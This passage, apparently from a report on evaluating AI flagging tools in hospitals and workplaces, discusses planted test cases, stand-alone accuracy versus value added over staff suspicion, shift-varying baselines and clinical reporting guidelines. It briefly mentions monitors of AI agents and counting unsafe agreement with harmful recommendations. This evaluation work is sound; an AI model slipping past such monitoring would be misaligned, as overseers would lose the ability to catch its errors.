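The company has to warn employees that it will plant test cases, which may make them more watchful than usual. Planted cases may also be easier to spot than real misconduct, so the company should use several kinds, including some modelled on its own past incidents, and report the results for each kind separately.

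### The case for stand-alone accuracy

Measuring a tool's stand-alone accuracy has advantages over measuring what its flags add to what particular people already suspect. A hospital that buys a tool can't know who will be on duty in three years. Overseers differ in skill, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), on human oversight of AI systems, notes that lapses of attention, low motivation and poor training can make them miss warning signs. A flag that is redundant for a rested specialist may be new information to a tired junior doctor. Stand-alone accuracy also takes less work to measure, and a buyer can use it to compare two tools on the same cases without surveying anyone.

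Amin and colleagues recommend marginal value for judging an AI that assists someone, not one that works alone. If a company plans to eventually run the tool without a person, stand-alone accuracy is close to the right measure.

Even then, the usual figure may be too high if the tool relies on clinicians' orders. Yang and colleagues warn that such a tool may lack key inputs where staff are slow to recognise illness, which is where it could help most. An organisation that wants a tool to run alone should therefore test it without inputs that depend on someone already suspecting a problem.

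Overseers vary in how much they notice unaided, so a test should include a wide range of them. Suppose day nurses notice 90 of every 100 sepsis cases in time and night nurses notice 60, and the tool catches half of what each group misses. The tool then adds five cases per 100 by day and 20 by night, so a test on day shifts alone would greatly understate its value. A fair baseline covers nights, weekends, new staff and busy days in proportion to how often they occur.

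The baseline also needs repeating, because staff leave and those who stay may search less carefully, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. Suppose nurses noticed 80 of 100 cases before the tool arrived and notice 70 of 100 a year later, and the tool catches half of the cases they miss in both years. Its unique catches rise from 10 to 15, but the total number of cases found falls from 90 to 85. Evaluators need to keep the original baseline to see this decline.

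### What reporting guidelines ask for

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the main guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, lists 27 items that such studies should report. These include the intended users, the treatments patients received, and measures of performance, such as clinical utility. No item covers what the users already suspected, so a study could comply with all 27 without showing whether the flags were redundant.

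Guidelines for later stages of testing focus more on the user. *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022), known as DECIDE-AI, covers small trials in live care and includes human factors. Its checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints, has an item for describing current standard practice, where researchers could report how often staff recognise the problem unaided. The guidelines for full trials, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, cover human–AI interaction and the analysis of errors, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

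Silent trials are the natural place to measure prior suspicion, but they had no formal guidelines when the scoping review appeared. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international group, CANAIRI, is writing some. Yang and colleagues have proposed reporting items that would cover much of what is missing. Researchers would name their recognition proxy in advance, repeat the analysis with alternatives, and explain how they handled routine orders and patients for whom the proxy never appeared. This would make the timing of flags much easier to judge, though a proxy still can't measure how strongly anyone suspected a problem.

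For AI agents in nursing, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* recommends moving from silent testing to assisted use and then to comparative trials. It also recommends counting failed escalations and cases of unsafe agreement, in which a person goes along with a harmful recommendation. The four figures GovAI recommends for monitors of AI agents do not cover what employees already suspected.
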